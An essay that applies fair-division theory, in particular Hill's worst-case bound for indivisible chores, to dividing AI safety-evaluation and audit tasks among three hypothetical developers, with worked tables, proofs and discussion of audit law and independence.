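# Dividing Indivisible Safety-Audit Tasks Among AI Developers: Does a Guarantee Based on the Worst Single Task Apply?

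## The division problem and an example with three developers

Fair division is the study of how to share things among parties who have equal rights but different preferences. It became a formal subject in the 1940s, when mathematicians studied how to cut a cake fairly. Economists and computer scientists have since extended it to burdens, called chores or bads, such as housework or the debts of a dissolved partnership. A job that one party must take on whole is much harder to share equally than a sum of money.

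Companies that build large AI models would face this harder problem if they agreed to share the work of safety evaluation. This work includes red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model, and audits of models already in wide use. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory body that the three companies were considering in September 2026. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body need not assign evaluation work to its members, but one that did would need a rule for dividing it.

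Fair division theory has a candidate for part of such a rule: a cap on what each developer must bear, known as Hill's bound, which depends only on the number of developers and on how much of a developer's total burden comes from her worst single task. (By the custom of the field a participant is "she", even when the participant is a company.)

### Why equal shares fail

If two developers must divide a single indivisible task, one of them does all the work and the other does none. Huang and Lu (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores*, use the corresponding example of one desirable item that two people value equally to explain why the classical standards of fairness fail when items are indivisible. A coin toss would give both developers the same chance of avoiding the work, but one of them would still have to do all of it.

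Some real evaluation work is indivisible in this way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus. They put 153 people through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 77 of them with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and 76 with only ordinary internet access. Four people in the first group and five in the second finished the core sequence of procedures, so even at full size the trial had little power to detect a difference. If three companies had each run a third of it, each could have expected about three finishers across both groups and would have learned almost nothing alone. They could have followed one protocol and pooled the results, but that would still have been a single trial.

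Indivisible tasks also differ greatly in size. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark, a fixed set of test exercises for a model, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough human trial costs millions. A developer who gets the trial may therefore bear a larger burden than one who gets several benchmarks. Li, Moulin and colleagues (2023), in *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads*, use the term "chore from hell" for the extreme case in which one item carries nearly all of the burden.

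### Three developers and seven tasks

In the following example, developers A, B and C have agreed that seven evaluation tasks must get done. The scenario and costs are invented, but the kinds of work are realistic. Most of them follow a European Commission tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, in which the Commission sought outside help with assessing AI models and split the work into six lots. Each column shows one developer's cost for each task as a percentage of its total cost for all seven.

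| Task | Work | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Biological-misuse red-team campaign | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| T2 | Cyber-capability test | 12 | 26 | 16 |
| T3 | Loss-of-control test | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| T4 | Study of harmful manipulation | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| T5 | Audit of a widely used model | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| T6 | Software for testing AI agents | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| T7 | Regular briefings on new risks | 8 | 6 | 8 |
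| | All seven tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The costs might differ because A employs no biologists and would have to build a laboratory programme from nothing, while B, whose worst task is the cyber test, lacks a stock of unpublished software flaws to test with. The head of one evaluation company said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. C's costs are fairly even.

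A task here is an indivisible piece of evaluation work that exactly one developer must carry out, though that developer may hire help. For example, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI staff, 2026) reports that the Commission's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks went to a single consortium for three years, and that the consortium brought in three subcontractors. This still counts as one task with one bearer when tasks are divided.

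A developer's cost function gives the cost to her of every possible set of tasks, on a scale where all the tasks together cost 100%. Seven tasks form 128 sets, counting the empty one, so in principle each developer has 128 numbers to report. The table lists only seven per developer because it assumes costs are additive, meaning that the cost of a set is the sum of the costs of its tasks. For example, T2 and T3 together cost B 26% + 18% = 44%. This is a strong assumption. If the team B assembled for T2 could go straight on to T3, the pair would cost less than 44%, and the table would overstate B's cost.

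### Proportional share and minimax share

The proportional share is a developer's total cost divided by the number of developers. With three developers, it is 33.3% of each developer's own total, however that total is spread across tasks. If the tasks were divisible, every developer could take a third of each one and nobody would bear more than this share. Li, Li and Liu (2026), in *Exact Hill's Shares Are Simultaneous Guarantees*, point out that this standard becomes impossible to meet once a single item makes up a large part of someone's total. In the example, A exceeds 33.3% by taking T1 alone.

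The minimax share allows for such lumps. Imagine that A must sort the seven tasks into three bundles and that B and C choose first. A has to reckon with being left with the worst bundle, so the sensible course is to make the heaviest bundle as light as possible. The cost of that bundle is A's minimax share. For a cost function c and n developers:

minimax share = the minimum, over all ways of splitting the tasks into bundles P₁, …, Pₙ, of the largest of c(P₁), …, c(Pₙ)

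Many papers use the term "maximin share" (MMS), which comes from the division of goods, where the person who splits wants the smallest bundle to be as large as possible. Huang and Lu remark that "minimax" would suit chores better.

| Developer | A most even split | Costs of the bundles | Minimax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T1 / T2, T3, T5 / T4, T6, T7 | 40 / 32 / 28 | 40 |
| B | T2, T6 / T3, T5, T7 / T1, T4 | 34 / 34 / 32 | 34 |
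| C | T1, T4 / T2, T6, T7 / T3, T5 | 34 / 34 / 32 | 34 |

No split does better. One of A's bundles must contain T1, so A's heaviest bundle costs at least 40. For B and C, every task has an even cost, so every bundle does too. Three bundles of 32 or less would add up to at most 96, which is less than the total, so some bundle must cost at least 34.

With seven tasks and three bundles there are 365 different splits, which a computer can go through instantly. With 40 tasks there are about two quintillion. Finding the exact minimax share is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every list of costs as the list grows. A developer also can't easily see the figure by looking at a list of costs, which matters if she has to explain it to her board.

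### Guarantees and tests

A guarantee is a cap on a developer's cost that she can compute from her own cost function and the number of developers. Whatever cost functions the developers have, there must be a single assignment of the tasks that keeps every developer within her cap. Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, compare a guarantee to a contract. Whoever assigns the items offers every participant the same terms, which are useful only if the assigner can honour all the contracts together. They write about goods, where the guarantee is a minimum value rather than a maximum cost, but the same idea applies to tasks.

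The guarantee appeals to a developer because she can work out her worst case before she joins, without knowing how good the others are at biology or trusting what they say about it.

A cap of 100% is a valid but useless guarantee, since no developer can bear more than the total. A cap of 33.3% cannot be guaranteed. If B and C had the same costs as A, one of the three would have to take T1 and bear at least 40%, so no guarantee for A can be below 40%. The same reasoning with three copies of B shows that no guarantee for B can be below 34%. Li, Moulin and colleagues state the general rule that a guarantee can never be lower than the minimax share, because the other participants might have identical costs.

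The minimax share itself can serve as the cap when there are two developers. One splits the tasks as evenly as she can, and the other picks the bundle with the lower cost by her own cost function. This cap cannot be guaranteed for three or more developers, because for some rare cost functions every assignment puts at least one developer above her minimax share.

The example is not one of those rare cases. If A takes T2, T4 and T5, B takes T1 and T6, and C takes T3 and T7, they bear 32%, 28% and 28% of their own totals. All three are below even the proportional share, because B and C find T1 much less burdensome than A does. But this result depends on how burdensome B and C find the tasks, and A could not have counted on it before knowing that.

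Much of the literature on indivisible chores instead tests a finished assignment. A popular test is envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1. *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (2026) defines it as requiring that any participant who prefers someone else's bundle would stop envying it if a single chore were dropped from her own. Some assignment always passes. In this example, one passing assignment gives T1 and T7 to A, T2 and T3 to B, and T4, T5 and T6 to C. B puts the cost of her own bundle at 44 and A's at only 26, but without T2 her bundle falls to 18 and the envy is gone. A and C pass in the same way. Yet A, B and C bear 48%, 44% and 36%, each more than her minimax share, even though the same costs allow an assignment in which they bear 32%, 28% and 28%.

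If costs are additive and A's bundle minus its worst task costs no more than either of the other two bundles, A cannot bear more than 60%. Li, Moulin and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they object that tests of this kind give participants no guaranteed limit on what they will bear. But this limit is a by-product of the test, and it is loose, at 20 points above A's minimax share. A company that has to approve a budget before it signs would want a tighter figure.

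### Percentages are not money

Each column of the table adds up to 100 because the costs are scaled. Scaling removes the currency, so the assignment's costs of 32, 28 and 28 are not evidence that it is slightly unfair to A or that it favors A.

If all seven tasks would cost A $20 million and B $5 million, A's 32% is $6.4 million and B's 28% is $1.4 million, a far wider gap than the gap between the percentages. If the totals are swapped, the table stays the same, but A pays $1.6 million and B pays $5.6 million, and the assignment looks unfair to B instead. The swap also changes who can run the T1 campaign for less. It costs A $8 million and B $1 million under the first totals, but A $2 million and B $4 million under the second, so giving it to B then wastes money.

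Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects several decent reasons to scale anyway. Scaling gives each participant the same weight and prevents the crudest way of gaming a division, which is to multiply all of one's figures by ten. He also records the old objection that one person's gains and losses are not comparable with another's. A guarantee mostly avoids that objection because it compares a developer's cost only with her own total. EF1 avoids it for the same reason. *Jealousy-freeness and other common properties in Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (2020) notes that rescaling never changes whether an assignment passes EF1, but can change the result of a test that compares participants' levels of benefit.

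Scaled costs still let us compare how large a task is relative to each developer's own average. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) gives the example of an object worth 40% more than average to one person and only 20% more to another. Similarly, T1 costs A 2.8 times as much as A's average task and costs B 1.4 times as much as B's. T1 is therefore a larger part of A's workload than of B's, though it may still cost B more in dollars.

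Any cap a shared regime offers would therefore limit a developer's burden relative to its own total, but would leave open how burdens compare across companies. The cap cannot be lower than 40% for A or 34% for B and C. Can the organisers promise each developer a cap reasonably close to those figures before anyone knows the others' costs, and what conditions on the tasks and developers would that require?

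## Deciding which audit tasks can be shared out

Hill's bound assumes that any participant could take on any item. A relied on this assumption when it sorted the seven tasks into three bundles and allowed for getting the worst one. If the law required A to do T5 itself, or barred A from doing it, A could not receive some of those bundles, and the organisers might be unable to keep to a cap based on them. The organisers therefore need to find out which tasks could go to any participant before they compute any caps.

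In December 2026, large AI companies cannot share out their main evaluation duties, because each company must arrange an examination of its own systems and no other company can take over that duty. The work that developers could share is mostly on the tests and tools that several of them need to carry out these duties.

### Each company answers for its own systems

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. First, the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third,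 an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each will form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by then. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

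These commitments do not move work from one company to another. Google needs an auditor for its own controls, and examining Meta's would not help it keep its promise. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could eventually use those meetings to draw up a list of shared tasks.

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits by law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The rule covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company that skips its annual audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

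The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party to audit its own compliance with the Act's safety rules, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If A, B and C all came under the Act, A could not meet its obligation by auditing B. If C offered to arrange all three audits and then failed to, A would still be liable for its own missing audit. A developer may instead comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, so a single audit might eventually satisfy two governments, but it would still cover only one company.

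The Act does make large developers share one burden, the state's cost of administering the law, and each pays a pro rata share. Because the state can divide this cost into amounts of any size, no developer needs a cap to protect it from being assigned a large indivisible item.

The most detailed proposal for audits of this kind also has auditors assess one company at a time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that third parties with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that the auditor should examine the whole company, because a good result for one part can mislead. A company might control its main product well but run a riskier model internally. Or it might protect its public service but leave its model weights, the numbers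 that make up a trained model, open to theft.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit usually takes a few weeks and covers one system, and the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. A level 2 audit takes months, and the auditor interviews staff and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Level 3 is a multi-year engagement in which the auditor may examine any system or decision. Level 4 is meant to catch deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company, reliably enough that it could support a treaty between states. The paper recommends level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Its authors considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible when it appeared in January 2026.

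Audit work becomes harder to share as the level rises. A level 1 auditor spends much of the time running tests for dangerous capabilities, and many of those tests would work on another company's model. A level 2 auditor also reads one company's decision records and talks to its staff, which tells the auditor little about other companies.

### Work that several developers need

Test questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons are an obvious thing to share, since one company can write them and several can run them on their models. Brundage and colleagues see a similar case for joint industry investment in testing infrastructure, based on food and product safety. One reason is that a single failure can hurt every producer, as when distrust spread across companies after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal. They also want AI companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research needed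 to make the top two levels of assurance workable.

Large human trials can serve several companies as well. The one by Hong and colleagues produced evidence relevant to three developers at once.

Tests of open-weight models are perhaps the best candidates for sharing. The developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. A, B and C could each study the same copy from the inside without asking its maker for permission. That copy also stays the same, whereas a company that hosts its own model can change the model or its filters soon after a test, and the result may be out of date within days. Users can retrain an open-weight model, however, and a test of the original is less informative about the altered versions. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models mostly outside their proposal, partly because much of it deals with access problems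 that these models do not always raise.

Companies and governments have already tested some AI systems developed by others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Third parties also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Brundage and colleagues list all of these in their summary of current practice, but they do not explain there how the parties chose who would run which test.

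These cases probably couldn't teach the organisers much about dividing tasks. When two companies test each other's models, the arrangement settles who does what, because swapping tasks would leave each company testing its own model. When a government institute does the testing, the work passes from a developer to the public, and the other developers' workloads don't change.

With three companies, the organisers would have a limited choice of who runs each test. Suppose A, B and C each submit one closed model, whose weights they keep private. There are 27 ways to assign the three tests, one per model, among the companies. No company tests its own model in only 8 of these, and each company runs exactly one test in only 2 of the 8. A cap that assumes all 27 are available might not hold when the organisers can use only 8, and tasks that some participants may not do need a separate mathematical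 analysis.

### Three questions to ask about each task

The organisers can screen a proposed task with three questions:

1. Could more than one participant do it?
2. Would the result serve all the participants?
3. Would whoever does it be independent enough of the system under test?

If only one participant can do a task, there is nothing to divide. For example, only A can monitor its own models during training, because B and C have no access to A's training systems. T1 can still be shared out even though it is expensive for A, because A could hire biologists or pay a laboratory. The 40% in A's column already reflects that difficulty. If A could not legally handle the materials for T1, B and C could still divide the work between them, but a cap computed for three developers would not cover it.

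The second question distinguishes work that benefits every company from work that mainly benefits one. If A reviews how B decides to release its models, A does most of the work but B gets most of the benefit. A suite of cyber tests benefits all three companies only if all three may use it, so their agreement has to specify who receives the results and when. The company that did the task could gain a real commercial advantage if it saw the findings six months before its competitors.

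Independence is the hardest of the three to judge. A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, because it wants to release the model quickly but must also decide whether the model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can pressure safety teams to test less or to approve a release too early. A competitor has the opposite problem, since it might profit from a damning report. Two competitors that test each other might both decide to be lenient.

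Existing rules only partly deal with this. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and barred developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the findings. So B could not audit A if it owned shares in A. But the Act does not expressly ban auditing a competitor. The White House accord seems looser still. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules. Still, if she is right about the text, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

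Shared test suites raise a less obvious independence problem. If B writes the cyber test that everyone uses, B knows the questions and could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in test environments that the audited company cannot observe, so that it cannot prepare its model for the test. B could write the questions for A and C while C writes the questions for B, or an outside body could add questions that none of the three has seen.

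The table applies the three questions to several kinds of work.

| Proposed task | Who could do it? | Which developers benefit? | Is the performer independent? | Suitable for sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring A's models during training | Only A | Mainly A | No | No |
| Arranging A's yearly audit in Illinois | Only A | Mainly A | The hired auditor must be | No |
| Testing A's closed model | B or C | Mainly A | Partly, as both compete with A | Not under a cap that assumes anyone could do it |
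| Testing an outside company's open-weight model | A, B or C | All three | Mostly, though all compete with its maker | Yes |
| Writing a common test suite | A, B or C | All three | Yes, if the author's models face other questions | Yes |

Whether the seven tasks in the example can be shared out depends on what they examine. Suppose that T1 to T5 all concern one popular open-weight model from a company outside the agreement. A, B and C want to know how dangerous it is because it shows what help an attacker could get without using their own products. T5 then covers only the model, since the three have no right to inspect its maker's records. T6 produces software that all three will use, and all three receive the briefings in T7. Any of them could do any task at the costs already given, and none of them owns the model. But they compete with its maker, so they should fix the test methods in advance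 and let another member repeat a sample of the tests. On these terms, all seven tasks can go into the pool.

If T5 were an audit of B's own model instead, B could not take part in it. The other six tasks would still be suitable, and the simplest solution would be to remove T5 and recompute each developer's costs as percentages of its total for those six.

The organisers have to remove duties that stay with one company before they scale the costs. Suppose A's own yearly audit costs it as much as T1 does. If A included that audit, its total would rise from 100 to 140, and T1 would seem to make up about 29% of A's burden instead of 40%. The organisers would then calculate Hill's bound from the wrong fraction, and the cap would depend partly on work that nobody can reassign.

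### Why not leave the testing to outsiders?

A shared regime could also hire independent auditors for every task. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting companies certify themselves. They add that outsiders are less prone to groupthink, and that auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns and pass on good practice. Customers and insurers also have more reason to believe a report from someone who does not sell the product.

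Hiring an outsider does not remove every conflict of interest. The same paper cites the serious audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few large AI developers, so their auditors could easily end up in that position. The paper therefore requires that someone other than the audited company pay for level 3 audits. When companies share an auditor, confidential information might also leak from one to another. That risk would presumably be greater if the tester were a competitor.

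The usual reply in favor of developers is that they have access and skills that outsiders lack. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. Skilled auditors may also be scarce. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the Illinois law as requiring an audit from a profession that does not exist.

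The point about access is weaker than it first appears, because a developer has special access only to its own systems, which it should not be judging. It is also an outsider when it tests a competitor's closed model, and the competitor has extra reason to keep secrets from it. Everyone has the same access to an open-weight model. Lawmakers can also give auditors access directly. The Illinois General Assembly gave them a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although a developer may make them read those materials on its premises and restrict the notes they take.

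The point about skill is stronger. Simple questions do not always reveal what a model can do, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a level 1 audit will miss capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. People who build models for a living are likely to be good at bringing them out. An audit firm can hire or contract with such people, and the Illinois law expects auditors to have experience of doing so, but supply may take years to meet demand.

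It seems sensible to let developers test open-weight models and build common tools, but not judge closed models or company conduct. If the group instead hired one outside firm to do all the tasks and split the bill, the problem of indivisible tasks would mostly disappear, because the developers would be dividing money.

### Published costs are rough

Good figures for the cost of this work are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit might cost about $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain. They also expect that automation could lower the costs, though higher stakes might lead auditors to spend the savings on more computing power.

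The estimates are for audits of companies, so they are a poor guide to the price of a pooled task. A red-team campaign is only one part of these audits, and the estimates don't price it separately. They also don't separate the auditor's fee from the company's staff time, although the paper says that higher levels require more from both the auditor and the company. SecureBio's estimates for benchmarks and human trials are closer to work that developers might share, but they are just as broad.

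Such wide ranges can change the worst task's share of the total, and therefore Hill's bound. Suppose a developer has four tasks that cost her $225,000 each, or $900,000 together, and a fifth that costs about as much as a level 1 audit. The fifth makes up 25% of her total if it costs $300,000 and 40% if it costs $600,000. A developer who wants a reliable cap will have to get quotes for the actual work, and should get the most careful quote for the task she expects to be her worst.

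## Computing each developer's cap from her worst task

Once a developer has removed the duties she cannot share and collected quotes for the rest, she needs only the number of developers, n, and her worst-task share, α, to find her cap. Her worst-task share is the cost of her most expensive task divided by her total cost for all the tasks. It is 40% for A, because of T1, 26% for B, because of T2, and 20% for C, whose worst tasks, T1 and T3, are tied.

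Hill's bound is the highest minimax share that any cost function with a given worst-task share can have. A's minimax share depends on how all seven of her costs fit into three bundles. Her Hill's bound depends only on the 40%, so it covers every list of tasks whose worst item costs 40%, including lists that divide much less evenly than hers. This makes it a cautious cap, but she can work it out by hand.

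### From lumpy cakes to costly tasks

Hill (1987), in *Partitioning General Probability Measures*, developed the idea for desirable things. He studied how several people could divide something like a cake that contains lumps nobody can cut. He proved that if no lump is worth more than a fraction α of the whole to anyone, then some division gives every person at least a certain value by her own valuation. He gave an explicit formula for this guaranteed value, which never rises as the permitted lumps get larger. Demko and Hill (1988), in *Equitable Distribution of Indivisible Objects*, studied how to divide m indivisible objects among n people whose values may differ, without an outside judge or side payments.

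Hill's theorem applies a single limit on lump size to everyone. *On Worst-Case Allocations in the Presence of Indivisible Goods* (Markakis and Psomas, 2011) lets each person have her own limit and gives a fast method for finding a suitable division. This matters for the three developers because A should not have to accept a cap based on B's worst task.

*Worst Case Compromises in Matroids* (Gourvès, Monnot and Tlilane, 2015) then showed that a better guarantee than Hill's is possible for some values of α. This is compatible with Hill's proof that the formula cannot be improved, because the two results use α differently. Hill used it as an upper limit on the size of the largest item, while Gourvès and his co-authors used the item's actual size. The actual size is more informative, so it sometimes supports a better guarantee.

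A 2022 survey listed the question for costly items, or chores, as an open problem. Li, Moulin and colleagues took it up in a 2023 preprint, and the journal version followed in December 2024. With two people, goods and chores pose the same problem, because making the lighter bundle as heavy as possible also makes the heavier bundle as light as possible. With three bundles, the heaviest no longer determines the lightest, so the formulas differ and the earlier results for goods can't be adapted just by reversing the signs. The exact formula for chores is now known for any number of people, while the one for goods was still unknown for three or more when they wrote.

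### The formula for three or more developers

The calculation starts with a whole number k. Set the worst task aside and suppose that the developer's remaining costs came from tasks just as large. A full round of such tasks, one for each developer, would cost her nα. The number of full rounds that fit into the remaining costs is k:

k = the whole part of (1 − α) / (nα)

Hill's bound = the larger of (k + 1)α and (k + 2)(1 − α) / (n(k + 1))

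Li, Moulin and colleagues derived the bound separately for a series of ranges of α. The compact version above comes from Li, Li and Liu, who also proved that there is always a single assignment that keeps every developer within her own Hill's bound.

In the formula, the large-task term is (k + 1)α and the small-task term is (k + 2)(1 − α) / (n(k + 1)). The three developers' figures follow, with costs as percentages of each developer's own total.

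| Developer | α | (1 − α) / (3α) | k | Large-task term | Small-task term | Hill's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.50 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 26 | 0.95 | 0 | 26 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| C | 20 | 1.33 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

For B, setting T2 aside leaves 74. Three more tasks of 26 would total 78, so a full round doesn't fit and k is 0. The small-task term is then 2 × 74 / 3 = 49.3. For C, setting one task of 20 aside leaves 80. One round of three tasks totals 60 and fits, but a second does not, so k is 1.

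It is easy to check a proposed assignment against these caps. The assignment that gave A, B and C bundles of 32%, 28% and 28% keeps all three well under their caps. The assignment that passed the envy test, EF1, gave A both T1 and T7, which she can add up to 48%, 8 points over her cap. Li, Moulin and colleagues count this ease of checking as a main advantage of Hill's bound over the minimax share.

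The formula was built for tasks of unequal size, and α measures how unequal they are at the top of the list. If all the tasks were the same size for a developer, she would hardly need the formula, since nine equal tasks among three developers means three each. The developers also do not have to agree on which tasks are large, because each cap uses only its owner's figures. For example, T2 is the worst task for B and an ordinary one for A.

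The formula does rely on additive costs, so neither term correctly limits the cost of a bundle whose tasks cost more together than apart.

### Lists that are hard to divide

Each of the two terms comes from a particular kind of list that no one can split evenly.

The large-task term applies when there are slightly too many large tasks to spread evenly across the bundles. Suppose a developer's worst-task share is 22% and she has four tasks of that size, plus two small ones at 6% each. If she divides them into three bundles, at least two large tasks must go together, so some bundle accounts for at least 44% of the total. She can keep the largest bundle at 44% by putting two large tasks in one bundle and one large and one small task in each of the others. In general, the list contains kn + 1 tasks of size α and n − 1 equal, smaller tasks that bring the total to 100%. Since n bundles can hold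 only kn large tasks at k apiece, some bundle must hold at least k + 1 of them and account for at least (k + 1)α.

The small-task term comes from a list with one large task and a set of equal smaller ones. Suppose the worst task is 16% of the total cost and six others are 14% each. With seven tasks in three bundles, some bundle must have at least three tasks, which together cost at least 42%. Without the large task, the six others would divide evenly, two to a bundle, and each bundle would cost 28%. The general list has one task of size α and n(k + 1) smaller ones that share the rest of the cost equally. That is one task too many for k + 1 in each of the n bundles, so some bundle has at least k + 2.

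At C's worst-task share of 20%, the two kinds of list are equally bad. A list with four tasks of 20% and two of 10% forces a bundle of 40%, and so does a list with one task of 20% and six of 13.3%. C's real list (20, 20, 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8) is easier to divide than either, but a cap computed from the 20% alone is the same for all three.

The bound also applies to unequal tasks. These lists use equal ones only because they are the hardest to fit around a large task. A real list usually has some very small items, such as B's briefings at 6%, that can fill the gaps between bundles.

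When there are few tasks, a developer's cap can be lower than the formula gives. Suppose C had only six tasks and the worst was 18%. The formula gives 41%, which comes from a list of seven tasks, one of 18% and six smaller ones. With six tasks, she could put two in every bundle, and no pair can exceed 36%. Li, Moulin and colleagues work out the bound for every possible number of tasks. For three or more developers, the large-task term alone is enough whenever there are at most n(k + 1) tasks. The caps in the example don't change, because B's formula needs at least four tasks and C's at least seven, and the example has seven. A's two terms are equal in any case.

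With only two developers, the formula is slightly wrong when the worst-task share α is between 7/27 and 2/7 (about 26% to 29%). Suppose there is one task of 27.5% and five of 14.5%. If the large task goes with two small ones, that bundle totals 56.5%. If it goes with one small task, the other four total 58%. The minimax share is therefore 56.5%, but the formula gives only 55%. Li, Li and Liu give the full two-developer version, in which the bound is (2 + 3α)/5 in this range and matches the formula for three or more developers everywhere else.

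### Why no list is worse when k is 0

The lists above show that the bound cannot be any lower. It remains to show that a developer can always split her tasks so that no bundle exceeds it. This is easiest to show when k is 0, as it is for A and B. The worst-task share is then above 1/(n + 1), or 25% with three developers.

Let H be the larger of α and 2(1 − α)/n, which is the formula's value for k = 0. We sort the tasks from most to least costly and put each in turn into whichever of the n bundles has the lowest total cost so far. We claim that no bundle ever costs more than H.

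Suppose a bundle's cost did exceed H. The first time this happens, adding a task of cost t to a bundle of cost L makes the total, L + t, more than H.

1. The bundle already had something in it, because a single task costs at most α, which is no more than H.
2. Every task placed earlier cost at least t, so L is at least t. Since L + t is more than H, L must be more than H/2.
3. The bundle was the cheapest one at the time, so each of the others also costs more than H/2.
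4. If the worst task is in one of the other bundles, that bundle costs at least α. The overfull bundle costs more than H, and the remaining n − 2 cost more than H/2 each. Together they cost more than α + H + (n − 2)H/2, which is α + nH/2. But H is at least 2(1 − α)/n, so this is at least α + (1 − α) = 1. The tasks would cost more than 100% in total, which is impossible.
5. If the worst task is in the overfull bundle, then L is at least α, and so is the cost of every other bundle. Together the bundles cost more than H + (n − 1)α. Putting in 2(1 − α)/n for H gives at least (2 + (n − 2)(n + 1)α)/n. Because α is above 1/(n + 1), this is at least (2 + n − 2)/n = 1, and again the total is over 100%.

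So no bundle can exceed H, and the minimax share cannot either. The minimax share reaches H for a list with one task of cost α and n tasks of cost (1 − α)/n. Two of these n + 1 tasks must share a bundle, which then costs at least 2(1 − α)/n. The bundle containing the worst task costs at least α. The heaviest bundle therefore costs at least H.

The proof also gives the developer a practical way to split her list. For B, the sorting rule produces bundles of 36%, 34% and 30%. A slightly more even split exists, but the largest of these bundles is already far below 49.3%.

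Li, Moulin and colleagues use much the same sums in their proof, but they start from the most even split and argue by exchange. They also extend the proof to larger k. If the heaviest bundle cost more than the bound, it would contain at least k + 2 tasks, since k + 1 tasks cost at most (k + 1)α. Because the split is the most even one, no swap with a lighter bundle can leave both bundles below the old maximum. Every other bundle must therefore be fairly costly too, and the total again exceeds 100%. The exchange argument takes several pages for larger k because the heavy bundle can contain many different mixtures of tasks.

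### A larger worst task can mean a lower cap

B has the higher cap, even though her worst task takes up only 26% of her total and A's takes up 40%. This is surprising because one would expect large tasks to make a list harder to divide, and Li, Moulin and colleagues also call it somewhat unintuitive.

The table shows how the bound for three developers changes as the worst-task share rises. The last column lists task costs that force a bundle of that size.

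| α (%) | Hill's bound (%) | A list that reaches it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 |
| 25 | 50 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| 30 | 46.7 | 30 and three of 23.3 |
| 35 | 43.3 | 35 and three of 21.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 40, 20, 20, 20 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 and three of 18.3 |

The worst point in this range is 25%, where the developer may have four equal tasks and one of the three bundles must take two of them. Above 25%, a larger worst task leaves less for the others, because the total is always 100%. Until the worst task reaches 40%, the heaviest bundle in these lists is a pair of the smaller tasks, so it gets lighter as the worst task grows. At 40%, the pair is as heavy as the worst task, and beyond that the worst task alone is the heaviest bundle.

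The same thing happens at smaller worst-task shares, but the swings are smaller. With three developers, the bound peaks at 50%, 42.9% and 40%, where the whole list would consist of four, seven and ten equal tasks, respectively. The peaks occur there because each of those task counts is one more than a multiple of three. As the worst-task share approaches zero, the bound approaches the proportional share of 33.3%, because very small tasks can be divided almost evenly.

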